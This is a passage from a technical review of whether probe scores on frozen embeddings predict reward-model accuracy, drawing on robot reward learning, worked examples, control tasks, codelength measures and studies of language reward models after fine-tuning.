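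Another result from the same experiments resembles the mismatch in SIRL. An image network produces a separate vector for each small patch of the picture. When Liang and colleagues averaged these vectors into one, the success rate on RoboCasa fell from 32.3% to 9.9% for one leading network and from 31.2% to 6.4% for another. A probe fitted to the average would therefore evaluate a quite different representation from the one a patch-based policy uses.

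### When behaviour depends directly on the embedding

In *Sensorimotor Alignment*, Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026) make the comparison closest to reward learning. Their score requires no training. For each of 6,000 recorded robot episodes, they find the ten episodes with the most similar embeddings and the ten with the most similar motions, then measure how much the two groups overlap. They compare this score with earlier results for 14 frozen networks on 21 tasks.

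In one set of those results, the robot's reward was the distance in the embedding between its observations and an expert's. The correlation between alignment score and success was 0.77. For policies that imitated one demonstration per task (five in one of the simulators), it was 0.68, and with the largest number of demonstrations it fell to 0.24. Xie and colleagues suggest that more data lets a policy compensate for a weak representation. With only 14 networks, the interval around 0.24 is about −0.34 to 0.68, so part of the fall could be chance. If Xie and colleagues are right, the quality of the embedding should matter most when data is scarce, as it is for the coffee robot with its twenty labels.

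For agents that learned from ordinary task rewards, the correlation was between −0.19 and 0. The earlier researchers had found that these agents' success rates varied too much between runs to rank networks reliably, so even a good score would have correlated weakly with them.

Improving a policy can also worsen its probe results. *La-JEPA* (2026) reports that, for a robot policy on a frozen image network, adding future prediction to the policy's training raised its success on RoboTwin but made its actions harder to read from its features, at least with a nearest-neighbour method.

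In another experiment, information that a probe could read had little influence on what the robot did. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) took four policies that follow written instructions and changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene. Linear probes identified the newly named object with high accuracy, but the policies completed the new task in at most 11.5% of simulated trials and usually went for the original object. Their training data had repeatedly paired the same scene with the same target, so the policies could do well without relying on the instruction. A new reward head might avoid this failure if its labels depended on the named object, but it could also fail to use a feature that never varied in its training pairs.

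A newly fitted probe can also succeed in a setting where an existing head would fail. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, trained a robot policy on one task after another, then changed the camera angle, lighting and other details. Success on the earlier tasks often fell to nearly zero. A linear probe fitted in the original scenes could no longer locate the objects, but one fitted in the altered scenes recovered part of the location information. Similarly, if an owner moves to a new kitchen, an FPE calculated by fitting a new probe there could look acceptable even though the reward head from the old kitchen no longer works.

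*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie et al., 2026) reports a probe score, a pairwise accuracy and a behavioural result for one robot policy. A linear probe on the policy's frozen features predicted a score that is zero throughout failed attempts and rises towards the end of successful ones. The best probe explained 74% of the variance, but one on a random projection explained 56%, so much of the 74% did not depend on pretraining. Given two moments from the same task and time step, probes on the policy's features picked the one with the higher score about 92% of the time.

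They then used a probe to help choose among 16 candidate actions, and success at pushing a plate rose from 26.7% to 44.3%, though not every task improved. They also tried each candidate in a simulator first, preferred any that completed the task, and otherwise added the simulator's reward to the probe's score, so the improvement can't all be credited to the probe.

### A replication that would separate the causes

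A repeat of SIRL could show how much of the disagreement between FPE and TPA came from the mismatch in how Bobu and colleagues measured them. It would need about thirty embeddings, with several random seeds for each kind of pretraining. Researchers would test each embedding with all four combinations of a frozen or fine-tuned network and a linear or multilayer head. They would calculate FPE before fine-tuning and afterwards, on the network that the reward model uses.

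The held-out reward functions also need to change. In SIRL, all 20 were weighted sums of the four features that FPE measures, which is the case where a low FPE is most informative. Half of the new reward functions should depend on a fifth feature that the probe leaves out, such as the arm's speed. With 20 reward functions and five label budgets, this comes to 12,000 reward models, half of which would need fine-tuning.

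If FPE and TPA ranked the embeddings alike with frozen networks and linear heads but not after fine-tuning, fine-tuning would explain the disagreements in SIRL. If the two measures disagreed with ten labels but not with 190, the cause would be the difficulty of finding the right head from so few labels. If they disagreed even with 190 labels, but only on reward functions that involve speed, FPE would have failed because speed was missing from the list of features.

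## Why probe scores and preference accuracy can disagree

A linear reward head on a frozen embedding is a linear probe. A feature probe takes one embedding and predicts, say, the distance to the laptop. The reward head takes the difference between two embeddings and predicts which behaviour the person chose. FPE and TPA can therefore rank embeddings differently only because researchers fit and test these models under different conditions, which include the number of labels, what the model predicts, the shape of the head and the test data. Several of these conditions changed at once in SIRL, so its results can't show which one mattered.

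### A hundred numbers and twenty labels

Suppose that owners of the coffee robot care about two features, the mug's height and its distance from the laptop. Both are normally distributed with a variance of 1 and independent of each other. Each owner's reward is a weighted sum of the two, with weights of length 1. A researcher compares two embeddings:

- Embedding A has 100 independent numbers, each with a variance of 1. Two of them are the true features. The other 98 are irrelevant details, such as the angle of the elbow.
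- Embedding B has only two numbers. Each is a true feature plus independent noise with a variance of 0.25.

A linear probe fitted on thousands of behaviours recovers both features from A without error, so A has an FPE of 0. The best prediction of a feature from B is B's number divided by 1.25. Its mean squared error is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 per feature, so FPE favours A.

Now suppose a new owner answers 20 comparisons without error. The best head on B explains 80% of the variance in the owner's reward. By the arcsine formula, it ranks 1/2 + arcsin(√0.8)/π, or about 85%, of new pairs correctly. A head on B has only two weights to fit, so 20 labels are enough to train one to within about two percentage points of that accuracy.

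A head on A has 100 weights to fit. Suppose it minimises the usual cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on the squared length of its weights v. Its accuracy then has a limit, which follows in five steps:

1. Let d₁ to d₂₀ be the embedding differences for the 20 labelled pairs. Split v into a part that is a combination of these vectors and a part at right angles to all of them.
2. The part at right angles has a product of zero with every dᵢ, so it changes none of the predicted choices. It does increase the penalty, so the best head has no such part, and v lies in the span of the 20 differences.
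3. The true weights w point in one direction of a 100-dimensional space. A random 20-dimensional subspace contains, on average, 20/100 of their squared length.
4. The squared cosine of the angle between v and w is therefore typically at most 0.2. This is also the share of the reward's variance that the head can capture.
5. The accuracy is then at most 1/2 + arcsin(√0.2)/π, or about 65%.

Random variation in which pairs are chosen moves this limit by about two points either way. With m labels, the share in step 4 is m/100, which reaches B's 0.8 only at m = 80. A therefore typically can't overtake B before the owner has answered 80 questions.

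In practice it takes longer, because each answer reveals only which behaviour is better, and not by how much. Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, worked out the average accuracy of an ideal learner for noise-free labels and independent normal inputs. They also found that logistic regression with a well-chosen squared penalty does almost exactly as well. Their formula is exact only for very large embeddings, but for A it should be close:

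| Labels | Limit from the five steps | Ideal learner on A |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65% | 61% |
| 50 | 75% | 68% |
| 80 | 85% | 72% |
| 100 | 100% | 75% |
| 250 | 100% | 85% |
| 500 | 100% | 92% |

A passes B's ceiling at around 250 labels. Until then, the embedding with the perfect probe score gives the worse reward model.

Chance agreement explains much of A's low preference accuracy. If an owner weighs both features equally, each feature on its own agrees with about 15 of the 20 choices. An irrelevant number has a 4% chance of either agreeing with at least 15 choices or disagreeing with at least 15, so about four of the 98 irrelevant numbers will look as informative as the true features.

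With only 20 labelled behaviours, a feature probe's error would be about 1 − 20/100 = 0.8 per feature on A and a little over 0.2 on B, so FPE would also favour B. The disagreement in this example comes entirely from the difference in the number of labels, and a researcher could remove it by fitting the probe on as few examples as the reward head gets.

A penalty that favours weights of exactly zero could pick out A's two useful numbers from far fewer answers than the squared penalty requires. But this works only if each feature is stored in its own number, and networks often spread a feature over many numbers.

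### When a smaller embedding is better

Real embeddings show the same trade-off. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023) divides the errors of linear probes on 169 image networks into four parts, two of which were usually large. These are *usability error*, which remains however many labels the probe gets, and *probe generalization error*, the extra error from having a limited number of labels. With 20 labels, A has a usability error of zero and a probe generalization error of 39 points, while B has a usability error of about 15 points and a probe generalization error of about 2.

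Two of the networks, SwAV and MSN, differed in much the same way. With all of ImageNet's labels, a probe on SwAV reached 76% accuracy and a probe on MSN reached 74%. With three labelled images per category, SwAV fell to 37% and MSN only to 63%. Dubois and colleagues sorted the networks into five groups by design and training data. In each group, one network was best with all the labels and a different one was best with three images per category.

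Those networks differ in many ways besides size. Dubois and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using a single network, MUGS, taking 384 numbers from it instead of the usual 1,536. Accuracy with three images per category rose from 49.6% to 57.9%, while accuracy with all the labels fell by only 0.3 points.

Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, analysed mathematically how large an embedding should be. In their model, pretraining finds the principal components of unlabelled data and keeps the first m of them. Linear regression then fits a target on n labelled examples. One part of the resulting error comes from noise, and its size is

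noise × m/(n − m) if m < n, and noise × n/(m − n) if m > n.

Here "noise" includes both label errors and any part of the target that the discarded components carried. With 20 labels, the factor is 0.11 for two components, 3 for 15, and 19 for 19. It falls to 0.25 for 100 components, but the regression then misses most of the target because 20 examples span only a fifth of the space, as they do for A.

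The best size depends on how much data of each kind is available:

- With few unlabelled and few labelled examples, it is best to keep nearly everything, because pretraining can't yet tell which components matter.
- With many unlabelled and few labelled examples, a small embedding is best.
- With many labelled examples, there is little need to discard anything.

The coffee robot seems to belong in the middle case, but a small embedding has an advantage there only if the target lies mostly along directions in which the data vary a lot. In A the data vary equally in every direction, so keeping two principal components would almost always discard both true features. Compression helps when pretraining has already given the features people care about high variance.

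Tests on the Pythia language models suggest that having few labels doesn't always justify using a smaller embedding. Njaradi and colleagues trained linear probes on the leading components of the models' internal states to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With 2,000 labelled examples, the models with more pretraining did best with fewer components. With about 100 examples, the best number of components was high again, which Njaradi and colleagues attribute to a weak match between sentiment and the leading components. A hundred labels is closer to what one person will provide, so it would be risky to keep only the leading components of a language model's embedding just because labels are few.

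### Small features and errors that cancel

A feature can also be present in an embedding at too small a scale. Suppose an embedding stores the distance to the laptop multiplied by 0.1. A feature probe with plenty of data learns a weight ten times as large, so FPE doesn't change. In the reward head, the first step of gradient descent gives the scaled distance a tenth of the usual weight. Since the scaled distance is also a tenth of the usual size, its effect on the reward is a hundredth as large. A squared penalty on the weights has a similar effect, because the penalty for the same contribution to the reward is a hundred times as large. With few labels, the head will rely on larger numbers in the embedding that happen to fit the choices.

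Rescaling every number to a variance of 1 solves the problem if one number encodes the feature and nothing else, but it does little if the feature is spread thinly over many numbers.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) recommends reporting how much of an embedding's variance lies along the known features, and how well those features predict the embedding. The two features explain 2% of the variance in A and 80% in B, so a researcher who had seen only A's perfect FPE would notice a problem from this reverse prediction. It can also raise a false alarm, because it gives little weight to features on low-variance directions, even though a head with enough labels can still use them.

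Even with unlimited labels, FPE and TPA can differ because FPE measures how well an embedding predicts features, while TPA measures how well it predicts choices. FPE counts an error in the tilt of the hand even if the owner's mug is empty and tilt doesn't affect their choices. The embedding with only one of the four features was an extreme case.

Errors in different features can also cancel or add up. If e is the list of the probe's errors on a behaviour and C = E[eeᵀ] is the matrix of their average products, then

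FPE = the sum of C's diagonal, and mean squared reward error = wᵀCw.

FPE uses only the diagonal entries, so it doesn't measure how errors in different features are correlated. Suppose an embedding's error is 0.2 per feature, as in B, but the errors in height and laptop distance are always equal. An owner who wants the mug low and far from the laptop cares about distance minus height, so the errors cancel and the best head is right every time. An owner who wants the mug high and far away cares about the sum, so the errors add up to a reward error of 0.4 and the best possible accuracy is 78%. With B, whose errors are independent, both owners would get 85%.

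Bobu and colleagues saw a hint of this in their user study. Accuracy was higher for participants whose assigned preference involved both height and laptop distance, and the researchers suspected that the embedding had mixed the two features together. However, the difference was small and only six participants were in this group.

### A different head

For the owner who likes the mug at a middle height, a linear head given the exact height can't learn the preference, despite an FPE of 0, but a head with hidden layers could learn it from enough labels. Changing the head can therefore change which embedding ranks first. *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (2026) compared frozen image networks on a classification task with very few labelled images. Its score was the chance that a classifier rates a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.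 With logistic regression, a network pretrained on labelled images came first at 0.768, and MAE, a network pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, wasn't reliably better than guessing. With XGBoost, a decision-tree method, MAE scored 0.713 and overtook the network pretrained on labelled images.

But XGBoost also scored 0.689 on vectors of pure random noise. With so few images, much of MAE's score could be luck, and so could the change in order. Anyone who replaces a linear head with a more flexible one should run the same check on random vectors.

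### Different test data

A probe's error is an average over behaviours, while preference accuracy also depends on how researchers pair them. The best head on B ranks a pair correctly with probability Φ(2g), where g is the true reward gap in standard deviations and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Its accuracy is 58% for pairs 0.1 standard deviations apart, 84% for pairs 0.5 apart and 98% for pairs 1 apart. An evaluator could therefore report almost any of these accuracies for the same embedding, with the same FPE, by choosing which pairs to test.

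Wrong answers in the test set pull every measured accuracy towards 50%. If a fifth of the answers are wrong, a true accuracy of 85% is measured as 71% and a true accuracy of 61% as 57%, so the gap shrinks from 24 points to 14. Wrong answers in the training set make the reward model itself worse. Neither kind of error affects FPE in a simulator, because the program computes the features exactly. Noisy training labels can also change which embedding is best. When Njaradi and colleagues corrupted the training labels for several language tasks, the best number of components fell.

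More labels from the same source don't help with a feature that only looks relevant. Suppose that in the owner's kitchen the laptop always stands beside a lamp, so an embedding's numbers for the distances to the two objects are equal. The owner cares only about the laptop. Any split of the weight between the two numbers fits the answers equally well, and a squared penalty on the weights produces an even split. The head then ranks every pair in this kitchen correctly. In another kitchen, where the two distances are independent, the head captures half of the reward's variance and its accuracy falls to 75%. A feature probe fitted on data from many kitchens would still recover the laptop distance exactly. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot failed in a similar way.

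### Control tasks

To check whether a probe has found a feature in the embedding or learned it by itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed comparing its accuracy with that on a task that the probe can learn only by memorising. For the task of labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, their *control task* gives each distinct word a random label, which it keeps in every sentence. They then calculate

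selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and hardly affected accuracy on the real task.

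Two embeddings can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer because it makes individual words easier to identify.

For the coffee robot, a control task could give each trajectory a random score, label pairs by those scores, and test on new pairs of the same trajectories. With enough comparisons to find the best head, A and B would score roughly as follows:

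| Trajectories | A, real | A, control | A, selectivity | B, real | B, control | B, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 85% | 56% | 29 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 60% | 40 | 85% | 51% | 34 |

A head with 100 weights can give 50 trajectories any scores, so A has no selectivity on the small set, but it is more selective than B on the large set. The ranking of A and B depends on how many trajectories the researcher used, and neither row shows what a head would learn from 20 answers.

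Other researchers have criticised the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task treats "love" as always a noun or always a verb, though real language uses it as both. The best model for such a task is a pure memoriser, so the task barely resembles the one it is meant to check. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity was misleading. A probe that prompted the language model scored 74.5% on a control task, which made it look the least selective, but a comparison with randomly initialised models suggested the opposite. The pretrained model was evidently helping with the random labels too.

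Newer control tasks test whether a probe relies on a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which of a language model's internal states would lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. To control for this, the paper shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis beat their shuffled controls. For chatbot rewards, one could shuffle preference labels among pairs with the same difference in length, to check whether a head has learned more than to favour longer answers.

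### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard it is to reach a given accuracy as well as the accuracy itself. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the embeddings but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block without compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total is the *online codelength*,

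L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks. An embedding from which the probe learns quickly gives a short code.

Alternatively, Alice can send the probe itself. This *variational codelength* is

L = KL(β‖α) − E Σ log₂ p(label | embedding, weights),

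where α is a distribution over the probe's weights that both agree on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, and the average is over β. The first term is the cost of sending the weights, which is low if they needn't be precise. The second is the cost of the labels once Bob has the probe.

A standard probe on ELMo's lowest layer was 96.3% accurate on the control task and 93.7% accurate on the real one. Its online codelength was shorter for the real task, at 173 kilobits compared with 302, so codelength did reveal the structure in the real labels. Voita and Titov repeated this with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the control task for eight of them, but codelength was shorter on the real task for all ten. Codelength also distinguished a trained network from a partly random one more clearly than accuracy did. On a similar task, the trained network had an accuracy of 97.8%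 and a codelength of 192 kilobits, compared with 95.7% and 294 kilobits for the partly random one.

Twenty yes-or-no answers take 20 bits without compression. With an ideal learner, the owner's 20 answers would take about 19 bits using A and 12 using B, so codelength correctly favours B for this label budget. A is the more accurate embedding from about 250 answers, but its total codelength stays longer than B's until around 600 because the total includes the extra bits from A's early mistakes. A researcher with 1,000 labels who reports a single codelength would therefore recommend A, which is the wrong choice for an owner who will answer 20 questions.

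### The whole learning curve

Will Whitney and colleagues noticed the same dependence on the size of the dataset in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. Their ε sample complexity avoids it by fixing the acceptable loss ε and counting the labels needed to reach it. A second measure also counts how bad the predictions are along the way. If L(n) is the expected loss after training on n labels, then

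surplus description length = Σ max(L(n) − ε, 0).

The sum runs over all n, so it measures the area between the learning curve and the target. Unlike the online codelength, it stops growing once the loss stays below ε.

They show why a target is needed with an example much like A and B. One representation is the correct label with occasional errors, and the other is the raw data, from which a learner can work out the exact rule given enough examples. The noisy label is better with little data, and the raw data is better with a lot.

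The same thing happened with images of handwritten digits. With 60 labelled images, the embedding of an autoencoder trained on such digits had a loss of 0.70, compared with 0.88 for that of a network pretrained on photographs. With 31,936 images, the order had reversed, and the losses were 0.13 for the autoencoder and 0.05 for the photograph network. To reach a loss of 0.1, the photograph network needed 3,395 images, while the autoencoder hadn't reached it with all 31,936. With 60 images, Whitney and colleagues could report only that both needed more than 60, which was too few to rank them.

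For A and B, an ideal learner would give approximately these results:

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels needed for 80% accuracy | 160 | 10 |
| Labels needed for 90% accuracy | 410 | Never reached |
| Surplus description length, target of 0.5 bits per answer | 50 bits | 2 bits |
| Surplus description length, target of 0.4 bits per answer | 75 bits | Infinite |

Embedding B is far better for an owner who is satisfied with 80% accuracy, but useless for one who insists on 90%. Which embedding is better therefore depends on the target accuracy, which the manufacturer could choose by asking owners what error rate they will accept. If owners want 90% accuracy from 20 answers, neither embedding is good enough.

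The curve also depends on how the head is trained, and a penalty that favours zero weights could move A's curve far to the left. None of these measures would reveal the fault in the kitchen with the lamp if all the data came from that kitchen. The reward head would learn quickly, its code would be short, and it would reach any target accuracy. To detect the fault, researchers need test pairs from a kitchen where the lamp stands somewhere else.

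## Whether scores on a frozen embedding predict results after fine-tuning

The comparisons so far mostly concern embeddings that stay fixed while the head trains. Developers of language reward models usually train the network along with the head, which changes the embedding after the probe has scored it. A probe takes little compute and could still replace many training runs if fine-tuning mostly builds on the existing embedding, but probing base models is not worth doing if fine-tuning overwrites most of it. The robot experiments gave no general answer, since some embeddings worked best frozen and others worked best fine-tuned.

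A small amount of fine-tuning data can change an embedding a lot. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) took a strong public reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained it on 1,000 more pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer labelled as the better one. Training reduced the angle between the model's embeddings of sound and harmful advice from about 28° to 4° at the last token, whose embedding is the head's input. The head's weights barely changed, although they were trainable, so nearly all the learning happened in the embedding. With embeddings averaged over all the tokens of a response, training changed the angle by less than 9°.

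The retrained model still ranked the sound answer higher in about 90% of pairs, down from all of them before retraining, so the information was not gone even though the angle was smaller. But such small differences would be hard for a head trained on only twenty labels to use, as with the laptop distance stored at a tenth of its scale.

### Forty base models

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. They trained all of them on the same small dataset, HelpSteer2, using both the usual Bradley–Terry loss and regression. In the regression method, a linear head predicts people's ratings for several qualities, and the reward is a weighted sum of the predictions. They tested the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs on chat, safety and reasoning.

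About half of the 30 leading reward models on RewardBench in December 2024 were Llama 3 models underneath. Replacing Llama with the best base model of similar size raised the score by 3 to 14 points. (The paper gives these gains in per cent, but its tables show that they are points.)

Ahrabian and colleagues tested whether the base models' results on 33 common benchmarks could predict their final reward-model scores. Results on several benchmarks correlated with those scores at 0.8 or more. The correlation was highest for ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, using examples written to fool language models.

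Part of such a correlation is just size. A developer hardly needs a benchmark to guess that nine billion parameters will beat half a billion. Choosing among the best candidates is harder, and for this the study uses a measure called *coverage*. Take the k models with the best benchmark results and the k that made the best reward models:

coverage(k) = number of models on both lists / k.

With 40 models, two random lists of five would have 12.5% coverage on average, and two random lists of ten would have 25%. Ahrabian and colleagues kept only the benchmarks that identified at least two of the top five models and seven of the top ten. Even these benchmarks had fairly low coverage near the top of the list.

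Combining benchmarks worked better. A regression designed to use few predictors kept five: two coding benchmarks, one on toxic language, one on following instructions, and the number of parameters. For lists of five to ten models, its coverage was on average 18% higher than the best single benchmark's. However, Ahrabian and colleagues fitted the final version to all 40 models and measured its coverage on the same 40, so it may do worse on new models. They also estimated what kinds of text some of the models had seen in pretraining, from the probabilities each model assigned to a million sample documents. Adding these estimates cut the average prediction error from 3.2% to 1.7%, though overfitting could also explain part of this drop.

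The training method affected which base model came out ahead. The table gives RewardBench scores for five of the larger ones.

| Base model | Regression | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.1 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.5 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 84.3 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2 | 68.7 |
| Phi-3 small | 72.4 | 74.1 |

Phi-3 small ranks last of the five models with regression and second with the Bradley–Terry loss, although both methods used essentially the same responses. A single score taken before fine-tuning can't predict both rankings, though some of the Bradley–Terry runs may have gone badly.

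The score also depends on the version of the model. Regression scored 72.9 when it started from a Llama 3.1 8B that had only been pretrained, and 84.2 when it started from a version that had also learned to imitate good answers. Two later training stages, one on preferences and one on tasks with checkable answers, lowered the score to 81.6 and then 80.2. These results come from only one series of models, but they are a reason to measure the exact version that will be fine-tuned instead of relying on an earlier version's score.

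All of these predictors except size and training data measure what a base model can do, and none is a probe of its embedding. The study shows that differences between base models persist after fine-tuning on a small dataset, but it does not establish whether an embedding probe would have detected them.

### A probe that predicts generalization

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, used a probe for facts instead of rewards. They start with a relation that a language model already knows, such as which continent a place is in. They assign each continent a random animal, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia, and fine-tune all the model's weights on sentences that link, for example, Paris with the crab. The training sentences don't include the rule itself. They then test whether the model also links Munich, which was not in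 the training data, with the crab.

Before fine-tuning, they probe the model for the original relation:

1. Record the model's internal state at the name of each place in the training set.
2. Reduce the state to its 16 leading principal components and rescale each to a variance of 1.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict the continent, and measure its accuracy on places left out of the fit.

Mehri and Schütze compared probe accuracy with accuracy after fine-tuning for 70 relations in each of 11 models. Within each model, the two correlated at 0.87 to 0.92. Some relations are easier for both probing and fine-tuning because they have fewer possible answers or more familiar names. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for these differences, the number of training examples, and how well the model recalled the original facts. Recall correlated less strongly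 with accuracy after fine-tuning, at 0.63 to 0.74, so a model can recall a fact but fail to use it after fine-tuning.

The fine-tuned models' mistakes also resembled the probe's. A model that links Munich with the zebra has in effect placed Munich in Asia. The probe's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of such errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among places. The original model's top three answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

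This is the best evidence here that a frozen probe can predict results after fine-tuning, and something similar could plausibly hold for rewards. Learning that an owner dislikes mugs near laptops is a bit like learning a new label for a distinction the network already makes. But a reward differs from a fact with one correct answer, such as which continent a place is on, because it weighs several features against each other and its labels are noisy. The correlations also compare relations within one model, so they show which facts that model will generalize. They don't show which of several models will do best on the same task, which is what a developer choosing a base model needs to know.

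### Values left over from pretraining

A reward model can also retain unwanted traits from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models based on Llama or Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer. They then looked up the scores of words from a list that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value, *agency* (individual goals, with words such as "success" and "freedom") and *communion* (relationships, with words such as "love" and "family").

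Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma ones did, and Gemma reward models ranked communion words higher. On average, the top ten answers from the Gemma models included five communion words and no agency words, while those from the Llama models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever.

Public reward models differ in their training data as well as their base. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. On 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped shrinking. In runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, the gap shrank substantially only with roughly 100,000. Reward models based on Qwen leaned even more towards communion than those based on Gemma, and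 100,000 pairs did not eliminate their difference from either the Gemma or the Llama models.

The bias was already there in the pretrained language models. To show this, Christian and colleagues used a result from reinforcement learning. If training maximizes a reward r while penalizing departures from the original model, the best new model gives answer y the probability

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × e^(βr(y)),

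where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Taking logarithms gives, up to scale and a constant,

r(y) = log p_new(y) − log p_old(y).

Any two language models therefore define a reward function, the one that would turn the first into the second. The models' log probabilities can differ hugely on very unlikely tokens, so the researchers weighted each difference by the token's average probability under the two models. In the reward function that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest reward among 85,517 tokens and "Love" had the second lowest. "Freedom" also had a higher reward than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model.

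One-word answers are a narrow test, and the gap in word ranks doesn't measure how many ordinary preference pairs the reward models would get wrong. Still, if tens of thousands of labels leave part of a bias in place, the twenty an owner provides are unlikely to remove it. A feature probe could also miss the bias, because an embedding may represent both kinds of value well while the reward model built on it still starts out favouring one.

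Trying to preserve a pretrained network may also preserve its biases. Christian and colleagues tested a pair of public reward models whose training included a penalty to keep the networks good at generating text. The gap was still striking after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. These models differed from the others in several ways, so the penalty may not be why the gap persisted.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

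Preserving pretrained features clearly helps when the test data differ from the training data. Kumar and colleagues measured this in 2022 with image classifiers. The table gives average accuracy in percent on data like the training set and on ten shifted test sets, such as photographs for a classifier trained on sketches.

| Training | Similar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Head only, frozen embedding | 82.9 | 66.2 |
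| Whole network | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Head first, then whole network | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The frozen embedding's score would have underestimated the fine-tuned network's accuracy by two points on similar data and overestimated it by seven points on shifted data.

For example, suppose the true reward is 2(x₁ + x₂). The embedding is a single number, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the head multiplies it by v, which starts at 0. In the training data, x₂ is always 0.

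- If the embedding is frozen, minimizing the squared error gives v = 2. The predicted reward is 2x₁ + 2x₂, which is correct everywhere.
- If the embedding can change, v and b₁ grow together until their product is 2. The gradient for b₂ is always zero, because x₂ is, so b₂ stays at 1. With very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its initial value of 1, which leads to v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. The predicted reward is 2x₁ + 1.25x₂.

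Both versions fit the training data perfectly. If x₁ and x₂ are later independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the fine-tuned version misranks about 7% of pairs. The example also shows why it helps to train the head first. If v = 2 when fine-tuning starts, there is no error to correct, so fine-tuning does not change the embedding.

Fine-tuning did better than training the head alone on the two new test sets that closely imitate the training data, and Kumar and colleagues found that it can also do better when the pretrained features are poor. Stopping the training early did not fix fine-tuning's lower accuracy on shifted data. Even when they used that data to choose the stopping point, fine-tuning reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the head alone.

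### Anchoring a reward model to its pretrained embedding

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, looked for a similar problem in language reward models. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained each model on one dataset and tested it on all three in the same category. They call the change of dataset a *preference-domain shift*. The datasets can differ in their prompts, their responses and how annotators judged them. For instance, preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful.

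The labels were deliberately imperfect. A small reward model, the teacher, learned from half of the training data with the original labels, then labelled the other half for a larger model, the student. This setup imitates people supervising an AI system more capable than they are.

To limit how far the student's embedding moves, Le and colleagues add an *anchoring loss*. They keep a frozen copy of the original network and penalize the distance between the two networks' states:

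loss = preference loss + λ × Σ ‖h_t − h_t⁰‖² / (dT).

Here h_t is the student's final-layer state at token t of a response, h_t⁰ is the frozen copy's state at the same token, d is the number of values in a state, and T is the number of tokens in the response. The loss includes this penalty for both responses in a pair. The frozen copy is needed only during training.

Three numbers summarise each result. *Raw gain* is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on the training dataset. *Out-of-distribution gain* is the same difference on another dataset. The *net transfer score* is the out-of-distribution gain minus any accuracy the student lost relative to the teacher on the training dataset. The table shows the accuracies for Llama models trained on HelpSteer3.

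| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Student without anchoring | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Student with SEAM | 58.4 | 62.9 | 70.1 |
| Student with anchoring | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Large model with original labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |

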